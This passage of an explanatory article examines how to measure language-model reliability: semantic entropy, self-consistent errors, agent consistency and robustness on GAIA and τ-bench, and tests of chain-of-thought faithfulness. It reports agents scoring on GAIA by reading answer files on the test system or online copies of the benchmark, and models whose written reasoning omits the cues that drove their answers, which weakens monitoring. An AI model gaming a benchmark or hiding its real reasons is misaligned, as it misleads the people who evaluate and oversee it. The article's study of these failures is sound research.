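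The clusters also depend on how strictly the software compares meanings. "Queens, New York" implies "New York City", but not the reverse, so the rule would separate two true answers about Feynman. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar case where some answers gave the full date of an event and others only the year, which raised the entropy even though the model was right.

Semantic entropy is a method for detecting answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which its developers call confabulations. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. In tests on trivia, biology, general knowledge and arithmetic problems, each model answered every question ten times at temperature 1. Averaged over 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.790 for separating wrong answers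 from right ones.

A probe trained to predict errors scored 0.687 and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy doesn't use labelled examples, so new questions don't have to resemble old ones, which is an advantage when the data shifts. However, these tests used Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are now several generations old.

### Answers that are wrong every time

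Semantic entropy cannot catch an error that the model makes every time, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such errors are. They took a model's answer at temperature zero and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning as the original.

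This definition depends on the temperature. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 90% at temperature 1 and the choice depends on a single token. At temperature 0.5 its probability is about 99%, so the chance that all 15 samples give it rises from 21% to 83%. Some of these errors might therefore look inconsistent at the temperature that Farquhar and colleagues used.

Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On a set of science questions, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. In a made-up example, a small model gives 50 correct answers, 40 inconsistent errors and 10 consistent errors, while a larger model gives 80, 10 and 10. If all the correct answers are consistent, a consistent answer is right 89% of the time for the larger model and 83%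 for the smaller one. But checking for consistency misses half of the larger model's errors, compared with a fifth of the smaller model's.

They also tested how well different methods could separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUC for Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.633 | 0.819 |
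| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.625 | 0.763 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.461 | 0.882 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.729 | 0.908 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.792 | 0.925 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.866 | 0.941 |

Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy had AUCs between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. These low scores follow largely from the definition of a self-consistent error. If the method uses the same samples that defined the errors, every self-consistent error has zero entropy. No correct answer can have lower entropy, so the AUC can't exceed 0.5. The few scores above 0.5 presumably come from differences in sampling or clustering. The results for the other methods are more informative because the definition didn't require them to get worse.

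In the last row of the table, a second language model reads the first model's answer, and a probe examines the second model's internal values. Tan and colleagues tried this because the models they compared seldom shared self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. Much of the improvement can come from the second model being better. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the model's own probe scored 0.825, the probe on Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.874, and the two together scored 0.879. But a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters also helped. Although its probe scored 0.813 alone, lower than Qwen's own probe, the two together scored 0.845.

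### Repeating a prompt and rewording it

Rewording a question tests a model's robustness, but repeating it doesn't, since the input stays the same. The two are still related because both can change an answer that is only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

Suppose a model gives answer A a margin of 0.5 in log odds over answer B, and that rounding on a busy server can shift this margin by 0.01 while rewording the question can shift it by 1. At temperature zero, a user who repeats the original question will always get A, but may get B after rewording it. If the margin were 0.005, rounding alone could also change the answer. Different answers to the same question at temperature zero therefore suggest that the model is fragile, but identical answers show only that the margin is larger than the rounding error.

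Sampling at temperature 1 is more informative because it reveals the size of the margin. If the choice comes down to a single token, the model gives answer A 62% of the time when the margin is 0.5 and 98% of the time when it is 4. An answer that stays the same across repeated samples at temperature 1 will therefore probably stay the same under small rewordings. It may still change under a larger shift, such as a misleading clue in the question, if that shift moves the margin by more than 4.

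### Agents that have to succeed every time

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a booking system, to carry out a task in several steps. Researchers summarise repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> and pass^k is p<sup>k</sup>.

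| Success rate per attempt | At least one of five succeeds | All five succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 32.8% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59.0% |
| 99% | Over 99.999% | 95.1% |

Pass@k measures how often at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits a programmer who can check the results and keep the best one. An airline whose agent handles the same kind of refund every day is better served by pass^k, which measures how often all k attempts succeed. To get five successes in a row 90% of the time, the agent needs a success rate of about 98% per attempt.

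Agents with the same average accuracy can differ in how consistently they solve tasks and how much they benefit from retrying. An agent with an 80% chance of solving each task on every attempt has the same average accuracy as one that always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest. But pass^5, the probability of solving a task in all five attempts, is 33% for the first agent and 80% for the second, and retrying helps only the first.

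Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency and robustness separately for 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks that require web browsing and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Their protocol runs each task five times. For each of n tasks, they calculate the share of successful runs, p̂, and define outcome consistency as

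$$C=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. For prompt robustness, GPT-4o rewrites each task in five ways that imitate real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The score is accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. Similar ratios measure robustness to simulated tool failures and to changes in data formats.

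An agent can get a perfect score on one measure and a much lower score on the other. An agent that solves every task half the time, whatever the wording, has a consistency of 0 and a prompt robustness of 1. If an agent always solves the same eight of ten tasks, but only four of them after rewording, its consistency is 1 and its prompt robustness is 0.5.

Rabanser and colleagues report that, among real agents, larger models were generally more robust, but smaller models were often equally or more consistent. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. Outcome consistency remained low even for recent models. Most agents handled tool failures and format changes well, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely.

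They do not report a correlation between consistency and robustness across the agents, but one can be calculated from the rounded scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The correlation is about 0.17 between the overall scores and about −0.14 between outcome consistency and prompt robustness. The agent with the lowest outcome consistency (0.55) had the highest overall robustness (0.99), and leaving it out changes the −0.14 to 0.17. With 15 agents, a measured correlation of −0.14 is compatible with true values from about −0.61 to 0.40. The scores therefore show no sign that consistency and robustness moved together, but they can't rule out a moderate correlation in either direction.

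The tracker's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench* show how little the scores reveal without accuracy.

| Model | Released | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.761 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 1.000 |

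Claude 3 Haiku has a perfect score for prompt robustness because rewording the prompts didn't lower its accuracy, which was only 20.5%. It is also nearly as consistent as GPT-5.5, mostly because it failed the same tasks each time. If robustness is defined to require a minimum accuracy, the model would not count as robust for any practical use.

The differences in consistency are also small. The protocol specifies five runs of each task, but the figures in the table exactly fit three. For example, 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 attempts, which is three runs of each of the 26 tasks. If there were three runs, GPT-5.5 had the same outcome every time on 21 tasks, GPT-5.2 on 20 and Claude 3 Haiku on 19. A few runs can also agree by chance. A task that an agent solves half the time should score 0 for consistency, but on average it scores 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three.

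Consistency also depends more on the kind of task than robustness does. According to Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5*, GPT-5.5's overall consistency was 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench, while its robustness was 0.95 on GAIA and 0.97 on τ-bench. GAIA's open-ended web searches offer many more ways for two runs to diverge.

Several features of the experiment make both scores hard to interpret. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero to keep random sampling from causing differences between runs, but users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, so they ran those at their default settings. Some of the variation in reasoning models may therefore come from sampling. For the other models, some of it may come from server load, which is unrelated to the agent's design.

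The rewordings may also be too easy. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewritten version first asks whether the tower is in France and then asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the country or the capital. A rewording that gives away part of the answer can hide a loss of accuracy elsewhere.

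An agent can pass tests of both repetition and rewording by taking shortcuts. While auditing the GAIA benchmark, Princeton researchers found that agents could reach the correct answers in a file on the test system, and that many went straight to online copies of the benchmark. The researchers have since blocked these routes. An agent that looks up the answers succeeds on every run and under every wording, but fails on any question that isn't in the file.

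### Written reasoning as an explanation

The steps a model writes before its answer, known as its chain of thought, seem to be the most accessible kind of explanation. If they are faithful, anyone can read them to find out what an answer depends on. For example, an agent that had copied its answer from a file would mention the file, and a reader could predict that the agent would fail without such a file.

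Researchers often test this by planting a hint:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, for example B.
2. They ask again and add a hint that points to D, such as a remark that a professor favours D.
3. If the answer changes to D, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models can write plausible justifications for answers that come from superficial cues in the prompt.

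Variation between runs complicates this test. Suppose a model answers D 20% of the time without the hint and 70% of the time with it. If the hint never turns an answer away from D, it accounts for 50 of every 70 D answers, or 71%. Reasoning that mentioned the hint exactly when it changed the answer would mention it in 71% of the D answers, and a researcher who expected 100% would wrongly count the rest as unfaithful. To avoid this error, researchers have to ask each version of the question many times.

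Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, do better on these tests. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 wrote substantially more faithful reasoning than other models. However, the experiment used only one set of exam questions and one type of hint, which encouraged the model to agree with the user.

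Whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint can depend heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* also reports that Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1. The model's reasoning mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

This asymmetry is a problem for anyone who reads the reasoning to find shortcuts, because a shortcut, like a helpful hint, points to the right answer in the test data. A cue that points to the wrong answer lowers accuracy, so developers would probably notice it without reading the reasoning. The evidence comes from a single model released in early 2025, though, and reasoning that leaves out a hint could still be faithful if the model would have solved the puzzle without it.

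*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to opposite questions and justifies it differently each time. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A. If the rivers differ in length, one answer must be wrong, which is clear without knowing the lengths. The paper found that reasoning models were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

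Another approach is to edit the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, and found that models could still reach the correct answer. In those cases, the written steps may have had little influence on the answer, but a model could also have corrected an inserted mistake without writing down the correction. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* cites Parcalabescu and Frank's argument that existing faithfulness tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works inside.

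That objection matters less for predicting behaviour. Something can predict what a model will do without causing it, as with the attention heads in Li and colleagues' question-forming models. The research organisation METR argues in the title of a post that a chain of thought "may be highly informative despite" its unfaithfulness, according to the reference list of *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026). For instance, a reader can learn from the reasoning that a model misunderstood a refund policy, even if the text omits other things that affected the decision.

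Unfaithful reasoning is most misleading when it leaves out a factor that will change. Suppose a model answers exam questions correctly because each correct option is slightly longer than the others, but its reasoning describes only the subject matter. A reader would wrongly expect the model to do equally well on questions whose options have equal lengths. If the omitted factor stays the same in the new conditions, the reader's prediction may still be right. *Lie to Me* describes related work that separates faithfulness from "monitorability", because reasoning can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors. Models from different families vary sharply in how much they omit.

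A developer can check written reasoning by treating it as a prediction. Suppose an airline agent refuses a refund and writes that the customer cancelled too late. Moving the cancellation to an earlier date should change the decision, while changing the customer's name shouldn't. If changing the name also changes the decision, the reasoning has left out something a reader would need to predict the next case. The developer has to run each version several times, because an agent that refuses 30% of identical requests will sometimes reverse its decision for reasons unrelated to the edit.
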